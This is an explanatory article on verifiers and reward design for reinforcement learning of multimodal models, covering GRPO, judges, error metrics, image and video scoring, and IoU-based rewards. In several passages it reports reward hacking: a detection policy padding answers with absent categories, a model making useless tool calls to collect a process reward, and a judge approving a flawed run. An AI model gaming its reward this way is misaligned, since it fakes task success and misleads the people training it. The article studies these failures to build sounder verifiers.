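# Verification and reward for multimodal agents: judging images and video that have no single right answer

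## What is a verifier, and why does a multimodal agent need one?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a verifier scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. The verifier takes the task and the attempt as input and returns a score for correctness. For a school mathematics problem, it can be a few lines of code that compare the model's final number with the one in the answer book. When the task involves a picture, a video or a computer screen, it may be impossible to write such simple code, because many different results can be acceptable and the verifier has to interpret the image, video or screen before it can score the result.

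A multimodal agent is a system that works with such material and acts on it. Mokaria, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Foundations and Frontiers of Multimodal Agentic Frameworks*, define it as a framework around a large multimodal model, meaning a model that accepts images, video or sound as well as text. The system perceives, reasons and plans across these inputs together, acts, and then goes round the loop again. A model that takes images or video with text and answers in text goes by the name of vision-language model, or VLM. Three tasks give an idea of the range:

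- Answering a question about a chart. A bar chart shows a shop's sales over four quarters, in thousands of euros. By how much did the third quarter beat the second? The correct answer is 14.
- Drawing an image from a prompt: "three red cups on a wooden table, the left one upside down".
- Booking a table in a web browser: "a table for two on Friday at seven, at an Italian restaurant near the station". The agent sees screenshots, and it clicks and types until it stops.

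The chart question involves an "agent" only loosely, because the whole run is a single reply. It is also the easiest of the three to score, so it is a good place to start.

### Once through the training loop

The model being trained, called the policy, receives the chart and the question and answers several times, each time from scratch. Sampling involves chance, so the attempts differ. Eight attempts might end in 14, 12, 14, 41, 15, 12, 10 and 20. The verifier gives a reward of 1 to each attempt that ends in 14 and 0 to the others.

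Raw rewards are not yet a training signal, because a 1 means little if every attempt earns it. Older methods train a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt with its siblings. The advantage of attempt $i$ in a group of $G$ is

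$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here the mean is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433 if we divide by the group size, as *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) does for questions about video. Each correct attempt therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Every token (a word or word fragment) in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. The update then makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable.

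In the form that *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives, the policy maximizes, averaged over questions,

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\rho_i$ is the probability of the attempt under the updated policy, divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. The clipping removes any gain from pushing this ratio outside a band around 1, so a single batch cannot move the policy far. The last term penalizes drift away from a reference copy of the model.

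Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare outcomes more weight. If only one attempt in eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65. If seven are correct, each gets only +0.38. If all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This happens often. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), which describes the training of two vision-language models, reports that in pilot runs the policy was answering more than half of all prompts with over 90% accuracy after only 200 steps. At exactly 90% accuracy, all eight attempts are correct about 43% of the time. The GLM developers therefore generated extra attempts and kept the groups with the most even mix of right and wrong.

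These formulas contain nothing about sales figures, cups or restaurants. The policy learns how to do the task well only through the rewards, so a verifier's error goes straight into the update. Suppose the verifier accepts any number within 10% of the stored answer. Then 15 passes, and three attempts count as correct. Those three get +1.29 each and the rest get −0.77. The attempt that misread the chart goes from −0.58 to +1.29, and the update reinforces it as strongly as the two that read the chart correctly.

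Training involves too many attempts for people to score by hand. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a text-only reasoning model, trained for 10,400 steps with 512 attempts per step, or about 5.3 million attempts in total.

### Rules, reward models and judges

A rule-based verifier is a fixed program, such as a string match, a unit test or a database query. Training against one is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes the final training of an open language model, introduced the term. Its method gives a reward of 10 when a program confirms the answer and 0 otherwise. The training used roughly 30,000 prompts, consisting of mathematics problems with known answers and instructions that code can check were followed. The gains were modest. On a set of grade-school word problems, the 8-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3% to 87.6%, while the 70-billion-parameter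 model stayed at 93.5%.

A learned reward model is a neural network that returns a number. Its training data usually consist of pairs of attempts at the same prompt, labelled with the one people preferred. *Reinforcement Learning in Vision* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) explains that training fits the scores $R$ so that $\sigma(R(A) - R(B))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, matches the probability that a person prefers attempt A to attempt B. Because only the difference between scores matters, a score of 3.2 has no meaning by itself and does not mean "correct". These scores still work well with GRPO, which subtracts the group mean.

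A judge here is a model that reads the task and the attempt, reasons about them in text and ends with a verdict, which a small program converts into a number. Anyone can set one up by writing a prompt, without collecting preference data. People can also read the judge's reasons, but these may be unreliable. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, show a judge approving a flawed web-shopping run and arguing that it was fine.

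Developers tend to prefer rule-based checks. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) recommends them wherever possible because they resist manipulation, and leaves free-form answers to a model. The DeepSeek-R1 developers used no neural reward model for reasoning tasks because they had seen such models fall to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score without doing the task better. The Tulu 3 experiments also support this preference, since adding a reward model's scores to the verifiable reward made the results noisier. However, *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), which deals with agents that operate graphical interfaces, describes rules as accurate but hard to extend to diverse, open-ended tasks.

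Many verifiers combine several kinds of check. For chart questions, the GLM verifier accepts numbers within a relative tolerance, except for years, presumably because even a tolerance of a tenth of a per cent would accept 2019 in place of 2020. It checks textual answers for an exact match first and uses a language model only if that fails.

### What the verifier receives

For the chart question, the verifier usually doesn't receive the chart. In *Beyond Where to Look* (2026), the policy gets the image and the question and puts its final answer inside a marked box, and the reward function takes only the boxed answer and the stored one. *VTool-R1* (2025) replaces the string match with a language model judge because chart answers vary too much in wording, but that judge also only decides whether two pieces of text agree. Both verifiers rely on the work of someone who looked at the chart to write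 the stored answer. Without a stored answer, a judge needs the chart and has to read it correctly.

The verifier receives the prompt for three red cups and the finished image, but it has no reference image to compare with because countless images would satisfy the prompt. Wu and colleagues name ImageReward and Human Preference Score as reward models for this kind of task. Both were trained on human preferences, so a high score means that people would probably like the picture, but it doesn't establish that the left cup is upside down.

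How a verifier can check the restaurant booking depends on what it can access. If the developers control the website, a program can search the reservation database for a booking for two people on Friday at seven o'clock. *UI-Mate* (2026) describes how to construct such tasks automatically. At a minimum, each checking program $R$ must return 0 on the starting state and 1 on a reference completed state. This rules out checks that pass before the agent has done anything. A program could still meet this condition without checking the whole instruction, for example by ignoring the time of day, so a separate stage stress-tests and repairs the checks.

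On a live website, the verifier has no database to query, so it receives the task and the trajectory, which is the full record of the run, including its screenshots and actions. Andrade and colleagues define a verifier for agents as a function of only these two inputs. The verifier has to work out what happened from the screenshots. A confirmation page may look perfect, but the verifier can't check the date if it is below the visible part of the screen.

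### Outcome and process rewards

All the rewards described so far are outcome rewards, which score only the final result. A process reward scores the steps along the way. In the booking example, an outcome reward depends on whether the right reservation exists at the end, while a process reward might give credit for opening a suitable restaurant's page and again for choosing Friday.

Outcome rewards need few resources and no theory of how to do the task. But Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforced MLLM* that the signal is sparse and arrives late, so a long failed run gives little indication of which action caused the failure. GRPO with an outcome reward clearly has this problem, since it gives every token of a failed attempt the same negative number, including those from correct steps.

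A solution can also earn an outcome reward despite faulty steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of training a language model on grade-school word problems. One rewarded only correct final answers, and the other had the model imitate full solutions written by people. When the same kind of reward model picked the best of many samples, the error rates on final answers were close, at 16.6% and 14.8%. Annotators then read solutions whose final answer was correct. They found at least one faulty step in 12.4% of those from the outcome-trained model and 4.4% of those from the other. The size of this gap is uncertain because the annotators often disagreed and the ranges around the two figures overlap, but the results do show that a correct answer can rest on faulty steps.

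Process rewards are also difficult to use, because a person or a program must judge each step. Uesato and colleagues paid annotators to do this. The VTool-R1 developers tried rewarding a vision-language model for using image-editing tools successfully and penalizing it for using them incorrectly. The model stopped using the tools when it was penalized, and when it was rewarded it made calls that met the criterion but contributed nothing to the answer. The developers went back to scoring the final answer.

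### Measuring a verifier's errors

To find out how good a verifier is, one needs something better to compare it with. This is the oracle, the best available measure of true correctness, often careful human checking or a script with access to the system's internal state. Suppose a judge and an oracle both assess the same 100 booking attempts (the numbers are invented):

| | Oracle: right | Oracle: wrong | Total |
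|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 36 | 18 | 54 |
| Judge rejects | 4 | 42 | 46 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Precision is the share of accepted attempts that are right, here 36/54 or 67%. Recall is the share of right attempts that the judge accepts, here 36/40 or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of wrong attempts that the judge accepts, here 18/60 or 30%. The false negative rate is the share of right attempts that the judge rejects, here 4/40 or 10%. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a verifier by its false positive and false negative rates in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*.

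Judge and oracle agree on 78 of the 100 attempts. That sounds respectable until one notices that a judge which rejected everything would agree on 60. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement to expect if the two verdicts were independent but kept their totals. Here $p_e$ = 0.54 × 0.40 + 0.46 × 0.60 = 0.492, so κ = (0.78 − 0.492)/(1 − 0.492) = 0.57. Perfect agreement gives 1, and the judge that rejects everything gets 0.

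High recall alone is little evidence that a judge catches failures, since a judge that accepted everything would have 100% recall. Andrade and colleagues found that even a verifier with recall above 90% tended to approve flawed runs.

Precision also depends on how often the policy succeeds, so a figure measured in one setting can mislead in another. If the same judge, with 90% recall and a 30% false positive rate, scores 100 harder bookings of which the policy gets only 10 right, it accepts 9 of those 10 and 27 of the 90 wrong ones. The judge has not changed, but its precision drops from 67% to 25%, so in training three out of every four rewards would go to failed attempts. Kappa drops from 0.57 to 0.28.

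## Why do images and video have no single right answer?

We can count a verifier's errors only if each attempt is either right or wrong. An attempt at the chart question is right if it ends in 14 and wrong otherwise. A picture needs a more general definition. Let the acceptance set $A(x)$ contain every output that would be a correct response to task $x$, so that an attempt $y$ is correct if it is in $A(x)$.

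Comparing an attempt with a stored answer $y^*$ is a shortcut. It works if some program $c$, written without knowledge of the particular task, rewrites every member of the set in the same form and gives that form to nothing else:

$$c(y) = c(y^*) \iff y \in A(x)$$

Answer-matching can work even when a problem has many correct answers. Suppose the answer is three and a half. Attempts may end in "7/2", "3.5", "3.50" or "14/4", and a few lines of code can convert each to a fraction and reduce it to 7/2. The acceptance set is infinite, since it also includes 21/6, 28/8 and so on, but it has a canonical answer because all its members reduce to the same form.

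Two good pictures of a harbour at dusk can't be reduced to a single stored answer in this way. A program could convert every acceptable picture into the word "yes", but that program would already be the verifier, so the stored answer would be unnecessary.

### Three cups and a bowl

The prompt "three identical red cups to the left of a blue bowl, all in one row" has 210 correct layouts if the row has ten places. There are C(10,4) = 210 ways to choose four places, and each choice gives exactly one correct layout, with the bowl in the rightmost place and the cups in the other three. A verifier that matches against one reference layout rejects the other 209 correct ones. Correct images can also vary in style, light and camera angle, which this count leaves out.

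The layout still has an exact criterion. The bowl's place number must be higher than every cup's, which one line of code can check. The code accepts all 210 correct layouts and rejects the other 630 ways of arranging three cups and a bowl. *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) builds its verifier on this idea. Its prompts describe coloured shapes, such as three red circles to the left of two blue squares. Code checks each requirement separately, without a reference image, and gives full credit to any image that meets them all.

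### Why similarity to a reference is not enough

Accepting pictures that are similar to the reference, instead of only identical ones, can let in wrong pictures too. Suppose the reference has cups in places 1, 2 and 3 and the bowl in place 4, and we measure distance by counting the places that differ. A picture with the third cup missing differs in one place. Each of the 209 other correct layouts differs in at least two, because moving an object empties one place and fills another. Any threshold loose enough to accept one of these layouts therefore also accepts the picture with the missing cup.

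The usual pixel metrics are peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which expresses the average squared difference between pixels on a logarithmic scale, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and local pattern in small windows. They suit tasks with a known original, such as restoring detail to a shrunken photograph. In other tasks, they can score a good image too low or a bad one too high. *When Text-to-Image Helps Editing* (2026) points out that SSIM falls sharply after a small shift or rotation that leaves the image looking the same. In its experiments, a GPT-4.1 judge looked only for changes that the instruction had not called for, and the judge's score stayed level over a range of settings while SSIM varied. The judge can be wrong, but it checked for something that a user of an image editor would care about.

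A good video edit may have to change a lot. *MiVE* (2026) notes that such edits can lower SSIM, while a less successful edit may score higher because it preserves more of the original. Training a policy on SSIM would therefore reward it for leaving the video unchanged.

Pixel distance can also fail when there is one target image. In *Charts Are Not Images*, Li, Rossi and colleagues (2025) study instructions such as adding a bar with the value 42. They edit the specification behind each chart and draw the result, which gives them a definite target. Yet SSIM and PSNR could remain high when the edit was wrong, since a bar of the wrong height may affect only a small part of the image. *Omni IIE Bench* (2026), a benchmark for image editing, still bases a quarter of its overall score on SSIM against a single target image.

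### Free descriptions have the same problem

When an image is the input, the answer may be a number, a name or a multiple-choice letter, and a grader may be able to check it by matching it against a reference answer. If the task asks for a free description, there is again no single right answer, because many different descriptions can be correct.

BLEU, a metric from machine translation, scores a caption by its overlap with a reference caption. *Sentinel2Cap* (2026) gives the formula as

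$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \mathrm{BP}\cdot\exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n \log p_n\Big)$$

where $p_n$ is the share of the caption's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference, $w_n$ is a weight (usually $1/N$) and BP is a penalty for captions that are too short. *Rigel* (2026), a paper on caption metrics, includes a picture with the reference "the man is riding up a hill on a motorcycle". The caption under test is "a man riding a dirt bike on top of a grass covered field", and its human score is 1.00.

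Five of the caption's 13 words match the reference: "a" twice, "man", "riding" and "on". No two consecutive words match, so $p_2$ = 0 and BLEU with $N$ = 2 or more is zero. Changing "motorcycle" to "bicycle" in the reference produces a false caption with precisions of 9/10, 8/9, 7/8 and 6/7. Their product is 0.6, and BLEU with $N$ = 4 is its fourth root, 0.88. ROUGE emphasizes recall, the share of the reference that the caption recovers, but on single words the correct caption still scores 0.5 and the false one 0.9.

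Datasets often supply several reference captions per picture, which helps, but nobody can list every good description. *CapProbe* (2026) argues that overlap metrics are especially unsuitable for detailed captions because two valid captions may share few word sequences, and that these metrics cannot assess relations. For example, "a cup left of a bowl" and "a bowl left of a cup" contain the same words but describe different arrangements. Learned metrics depend less on wording, but *VELA* (2025) proposes one for long captions and lists cases where it prioritized the references over the image and disagreed with human judgment.

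Giving the judge a narrower question helps more. For *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of intuitive visual reasoning, the judge receives the question, a reference answer, a rubric (a list of separate criteria) and the answer under test. By default it doesn't see the image or video, so that it won't decide for itself what they show. This works as long as the reference contains everything that matters. If an answer also mentions the colour of the rider's helmet and the reference doesn't, the judge can't check it. *VideoJudge*, which deals with text answers about videos, reports that text-only judges did worse than judges that saw the video. The two groups came from different model families, so the missing video may not explain the whole difference.

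### Three causes that often occur together

So far, the main reason there is no single right answer has been that many outputs are valid. Replacing the reference with criteria handles this, as the bowl rule covers all 210 layouts.

A request can also leave criteria unstated or make them a matter of taste. Even "to the left of" has more than one reading. For groups of objects, Li, Han and colleagues compare average horizontal positions and require a minimum gap. Without the gap requirement, 409 of the 840 possible arrangements of cups and bowl satisfy this rule, but 199 of those have at least one cup to the right of the bowl. For example, cups in places 1, 2 and 9 with the bowl in place 5 would pass. Most people would probably want every cup on the left, but both readings are exact, and the code can't be used to tell which one the user meant.

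Taste is harder still to judge. Li, Han and colleagues trained an image generator on flat coloured shapes. When they then gave it prompts about ordinary objects, it drew a vase as a flat, unshaded shape. The shape rules had never rewarded shading. Even so, annotators preferred the trained model's pictures to the original model's in 71.6% of comparisons on ordinary prompts, with 83.8% agreement between pairs of annotators. Captions also leave room for taste. The reference caption for one video in *Rigel* mentions a boy jumping a big hurdle on his bicycle, but a caption that mentions only a person riding down a mountain road also has a human score of 1.00. Whether a caption must include the jump depends on what the caption is for.

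The remaining cause is that the verifier may have to read the answer from pixels. The bowl rule's input is place numbers, but an image file contains colour values. Li, Han and colleagues convert colour values to place numbers using fixed colour thresholds, a search for connected regions and measurements of each region's outline. Their scenes contain eight colours, three shapes and plain backgrounds, but a red cup in a photograph may have a nearly white highlight and a brownish shadow, and it may hide half of the cup behind it. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) similarly contrasts mathematics and code, where correctness may depend on execution, equivalence or a hidden error in a step, with visual material, where the judge often has to inspect particular regions or pages for evidence.

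These causes are independent, as a few examples show:

| Task | Many valid outputs | Criteria unstated or a matter of taste | Verdict depends on reading pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number from a chart, with a stored answer | no | no | no |
| A completed Sudoku with one solution, drawn as an image | no | no | yes |
| Three cups and a bowl | yes | slightly | yes |
| A poster that "feels welcoming" | yes | yes | yes |
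| A letter of advice | yes | yes | no |
| A repair to a computer program | yes | often | no |

The number from the chart gets a "no" in the last column because a person has already read the chart and stored the result.

### What video adds

Suppose the prompt now calls for a ten-second video in which a hand sets down the three cups one at a time, from left to right. If each cup lands in a different second, each of the 210 final layouts has 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 possible timings, and the cups land from left to right in only 120 of them. The last frame can look identical in all 720, so a verifier that sees only that frame can't determine the order.

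For a text-only reasoning problem, a verifier often needs to check only the final answer. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that for video, the verifier has to check the whole sequence. Objects must also persist throughout the video. *Wan-R1* (2026) trains a video model to move an object through a maze. The reward compares the object's path with the best one, and a separate term penalizes walls that change or disappear. Without that term, a video might look like a solution even if a wall vanishes just before the object reaches it.

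Physical plausibility is a criterion that prompts mostly leave unstated. They don't specify, for example, that cups must not pass through a bowl. It can also be hard to judge. In *Generative Universal Verifier as Multimodal Meta-Reasoner*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked people and models to verify images, and even the people matched the label on only 82% of the questions about physical dynamics, compared with 93% overall.

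A verifier that checks only a few frames to save computation may miss a brief but decisive flaw. At 24 frames per second, the ten-second clip has 240 frames. If a cup vanishes for three of them and the verifier checks one frame per second, it has a one-in-eight chance of catching the error. Wu and colleagues note that rewards for video must cover coherence over time, natural motion and agreement with the prompt across hundreds of frames.

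### Is this peculiar to vision?

Text has the same problem. An essay has no single right answer, and neither does advice about changing jobs. The definition of an acceptance set isn't specific to images, and much of what people ask of a language model has many good answers and leaves most of the criteria unstated. So neither the number of good answers nor the role of taste can be what distinguishes vision from text.

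One can take the objection further, because answer-checking fails even in code, where a program can run the attempt. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks, each taken from a real problem report in an open-source project. A repair passes if it satisfies the tests that came with the project's own fix. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* presented an audit of 138 of these tasks, chosen because the company's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. The share would presumably be lower in the full set, since the audit covered only tasks that a strong model struggled with.

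Two of the faults also appear in the cups and vase examples. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced details of one particular solution. One test file imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task, so a working repair that uses any other name fails with an import error. Matching against only one of the 210 layouts has the same fault. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour missing from the description. One task described a single bug, but its tests also covered two others.

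OpenAI then recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are also broken. Some of these tasks have the opposite fault, with tests that let incomplete repairs pass.

So code shares two of the three causes, and executing it doesn't guarantee a good verifier. But the engineers could repair the `get_annotation` test by checking what the program does instead of what its functions are called. The program's output would then be text that another program can read without error. With a picture, the verifier still has to recognize what is shown even after the criterion is corrected. For example, the instructions to use the word "cup" at least three times and to draw at least three cups both set an exact minimum. A string search can check the first, but a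 verifier for the second has to recognize cups.

Puzzles are the clearest test because they can have a single correct final picture. Zhang and colleagues included mazes in their benchmark, and none of the nine vision-language models they tested in 2025 judged them correctly more than 59% of the time. Guessing gives 50%, and people reached 99.7%. Some of these errors come from failing to reason about paths rather than failing to see them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate the two in *OmniVerifier-C1*. They trained an image generator to draw solutions to mazes, 4 × 4 Sudokus and other puzzles, using a model as the judge that either had to work out the solution itself or was also given the correct picture. Giving the judge the correct picture raised the generator's final score from 67.8 to 85.3 on mazes and from 77.7 to 90.0 on Sudokus.

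Liu and colleagues explain the gain by treating the judge's error as the sum of a reasoning error and an error in judging the picture. The reference removes only the reasoning error. For a Sudoku, the judge may still misread the sixteen digits, which a program could compare perfectly if they were text.

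## Which visual tasks can still be checked by a rule?

A fixed program can score a visual task if someone has stored the correct answer outside the image and the policy answers in a form that the program can compare with it. The chart question meets both conditions because a person has recorded the answer, 14, and the policy must put its number in a marked box. "Describe this chart" fails the second condition, even if someone has written an excellent description for comparison. Developers work hard to rewrite such open tasks so that a rule can score them, but the rewriting always loses part of the original task.

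### Letters, numbers and strings

Exact match is the simplest rule. For a multiple-choice question, the program returns 1 if the policy's letter matches the stored letter and 0 otherwise. Its main weakness is that lucky guesses earn the full reward. With four options, a policy that ignores the picture is right a quarter of the time, and a group of eight blind guesses contains at least one correct answer about 90% of the time (1 − 0.75⁸). If two of the eight are correct, each gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as the two attempts that read the sales chart correctly. For this reason, *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* converted multiple-choice questions with a unique answer into fill-in-the-blank questions before training.

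For numbers, the usual rule accepts an answer $y$ if it is close enough to the reference $y^*$:

$$|y - y^*| \le \tau\,|y^*|$$

where $\tau$ is the relative tolerance. A tolerance that is too wide accepts misreadings, as the 10% band did for the sales chart. A relative tolerance also breaks down at zero, where it rejects 0.001 as firmly as 1,000. Units cause trouble too, since 1.5 km and 1,500 m are the same length. The GLM verifier passes physics answers with units to a language model.

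Counting tasks usually require an exact match. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a vision-language model from the video company Kuaishou, rewards a count only if it equals the stored integer. This rule is unambiguous but harsh on crowded pictures, since a model that counts 49 of 50 people gets the same zero reward as one that counts three. *Youtu-VL* (2026) specifies exact matching for small counts.

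When the task is to read text from an image, small slips should cost less than complete failure. The edit distance $d$ is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. The GLM verifier uses it to give partial credit:

$$r = 1 - \frac{d(\text{answer},\ \text{reference})}{\max(|\text{answer}|,\ |\text{reference}|)}$$

Suppose a receipt reads "Total 142.50", which has 12 characters. A policy that transcribes it as "Total 742.50" makes one substitution and scores 0.92, although the amount is wrong by 600. Transcribing it as "TOTAL 142.50" takes four substitutions and scores only 0.67, although the difference doesn't matter. The Keye developers reduce this problem by normalizing case, spaces and punctuation before comparing the texts. But if normalization deletes punctuation, 142.50 and 14,250 both become 14250.

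### Points and boxes

Some tasks ask the policy to show where something is. For "click on the search button", the stored truth is a rectangle with corners $(x_1, y_1)$ and $(x_2, y_2)$. *Agent Skills Should Go Beyond Text* (2026) gives the usual test for graphical interfaces, which accepts a click at $(x, y)$ if

$$x_1 \le x \le x_2 \quad\text{and}\quad y_1 \le y \le y_2$$

Many different clicks can be right, and the rule accepts any that land inside the rectangle around the object. But few objects are rectangular. A round button that touches all four sides of its rectangle covers π/4 of it, or about 79%, so a click in a corner of the rectangle passes even though it misses the button. Storing the object's outline would fix this but take more annotation work.

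When a task has several targets, the verifier must check more than whether each point lies on a target. Otherwise, a model asked to point at each of three red cups could pass by placing all three points on the same cup. *PointRL* (2026) therefore matches points to targets and also scores coverage, duplicates and the number of points.

If the policy has to draw a box around the object, the standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), which divides the area that the two boxes share by the total area that they cover:

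$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{\mathrm{area}(A \cap B)}{\mathrm{area}(A \cup B)}$$

Two 10 by 10 boxes, one shifted sideways by 2, share 8 × 10 = 80 units of area and together cover 100 + 100 − 80 = 120, so the score is 80/120 = 0.67. The same shift lowers the score much more for small objects. Two 4 by 4 boxes score 0.33, while two 100 by 100 boxes score 0.96. Boxes that don't overlap always score 0, so a near miss scores the same as a box in the opposite corner of the picture, and a group made up only of misses gives the policy no learning signal.

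The measure also works for time. If an event lasts from second 10 to second 20 and the policy answers 12 to 22, the two intervals overlap for 8 of the 12 seconds they cover together, so the score is again 0.67. The Keye developers use this measure for questions about when something happens in a video.

A verifier can use the IoU directly as the reward or compare it with a threshold. The GLM verifier uses a threshold and returns the share of boxes whose IoU exceeds it. The choice of threshold matters a good deal, since our shifted box passes at 0.5 but fails at 0.7. *GroundAnything* (2026) reports two related models whose ranking reverses. One leads by 60.3 to 52.4 on the aggregate score but trails by 4.5 to 9.4 at a threshold of 0.95.

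The plain IoU reward seems to work well for finding one object from a description. In *VLM-R1*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used it to train a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model on descriptions that mostly mention an object's position or appearance. They then tested the model on harder questions, such as finding the goalkeeper in a picture of a football match, which requires some knowledge of the game. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 63.1%, while ordinary supervised training on the same data lowered it to 54.8%.

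### What went wrong in object detection

In detection, the model must draw a box around every instance of several named things, so the verifier also has to account for the number of boxes. The usual metric is average precision (AP), which summarizes how precise the predictions for one category are at different levels of recall. Mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over categories. Shen and colleagues first used these metrics as rewards, computing them with the official evaluation code for COCO, a large collection of annotated photographs.

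That code skips any category that is absent from the image's stored annotations, but the training prompts deliberately included some absent categories. If a photograph shows a dog and a bicycle, and the prompt asks for a dog, a bicycle and an umbrella, the code does not score umbrellas, so reporting one carries no penalty. The policy learned to report everything on the list, often several times, and its answers kept getting longer.

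Shen and colleagues fixed this by multiplying the reward by

$$s = \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{L_{\text{true}}}{L_{\text{predicted}}}\right)$$

where the two $L$s are the numbers of stored and predicted boxes. Twelve predictions for three objects now cut the reward to a quarter. The effect was large, as these results on a subset of COCO show:

| Reward used in training | mAP | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
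| None (original model) | 14.2 | 56.1 | 33.8 |
| AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 | 11.4 | 45.3 | 31.9 |
| mAP | 11.8 | 46.0 | 33.3 |
| mAP times $s$ | 21.1 | 67.3 | 43.8 |

Training with either of the original rewards made the model worse. The second reward was mAP, yet mAP on the test set fell. The code ignores categories that don't occur in the images being scored, but all 80 COCO categories occur in the full test set, so none are ignored there. A metric can therefore be good for evaluating a model on a whole dataset but a poor reward for a single image.

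This case also shows that rule-based scoring does not always prevent reward hacking. It happened even though the verifier was a fixed program, the annotations were in place, and no neural network took part in the scoring.

The repaired reward can still miss invented objects, because $s$ depends only on the number of boxes. If there are three real objects and the policy finds two of them and invents an umbrella, it has predicted three boxes, so $s$ is 1 and the umbrella again goes unpenalized. The factor may also make a policy too cautious. In the largest model (32 billion parameters), training raised precision from 57.3 to 74.0 but recall only from 47.6 to 48.7. Shen and colleagues attribute this pattern to the penalty.

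### Building tasks around the check

The rules described so far need stored answers, and people can supply only a limited number. The alternative is to construct tasks in a way that also produces their answers.

One way to make a visual task checkable by a rule is to generate the image with code. In an example from NVIDIA, a coding agent wrote a program that scatters coloured stars over a canvas and asks how many there are of each colour. Because the program places the stars, it can store the correct counts without anyone labelling the image. A 2-billion-parameter model improved from 25.0% to 96.9% on this task. It was trained on supervised examples rather than with reinforcement learning, but the same stored counts could serve as a reward. The result is little evidence of how well the model would count people in a street, where they overlap, cast shadows and disappear behind cars. Keye's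 pre-training data includes more realistic images, made by pasting objects cut from photographs onto backgrounds in chosen numbers and positions. The counts and bounding boxes are still exact, but the arrangement of the objects is artificial.

Puzzles are another source of stored answers. The Keye developers start from one image, make a known set of edits and ask the policy what has changed. A program could solve this by subtracting one image from the other, so they also vary colours, layout and viewpoint in ways that don't count as edits. When the answer is a set of boxes, the reward is

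$$R = \lambda_F F_{\text{soft}} + \lambda_I\,\frac{\sum_m u_m}{\max(|\hat{B}|, |B|)} - \lambda_D N_{\text{dup}}$$

An algorithm first matches predicted boxes to true ones, using each box at most once. $F_{\text{soft}}$ is a graded score that balances precision and recall, $u_m$ is the IoU of the $m$-th matched pair, $|\hat{B}|$ and $|B|$ are the numbers of predicted and true boxes, $N_{\text{dup}}$ penalizes duplicates, and the $\lambda$s are weights. If there are two true changes and the policy reports four boxes, two of them perfect, the middle fraction is 2/4. For pairs that contain no edits, an empty answer earns a reward and any reported change is penalized, so the policy can no longer report the umbrella without a penalty.

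For geometry drawings, chemical formulas and circuit diagrams, the policy lists the edits in a small formal language. The verifier converts this list and the reference list to a standard form before comparing them, so the task has a canonical answer under the acceptance-set definition. Such puzzles train careful looking, but they give every edit equal weight, while someone comparing two versions of a circuit diagram usually wants to know which change will stop the circuit from working.

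The same developers generate synthetic videos with exact records of when, how often and in what order events happen. They report that the whole video stage of reinforcement learning, with about 31,000 samples, added roughly one percentage point on general video benchmarks. That stage also included captions scored by a language model, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the synthetic videos.

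A third method is to rewrite an open question so that it has a short answer. In the GLM report's video example, a caption is hard to grade strictly, but a program can check the answer to "when does the boy jump the hurdle?" The drawback is that whoever writes the question decides which fact matters, so a policy can learn to find the jump without learning to mention it in a summary.

*StructVRM* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed team, reports that about 63% of the exam questions it analysed had a form that a rule could check without rewriting, such as multiple choice or a single blank. The other 37% had several blanks, needed complex reasoning or asked for an open answer. The Seed team also rewrites some questions. It removes the options from multiple-choice questions to make guessing harder, leaving a blank to fill in, and splits a question with four propositions into four true-or-false items.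 Splitting gives more detailed feedback, but a policy that guesses at random still gets half of the items right on average.

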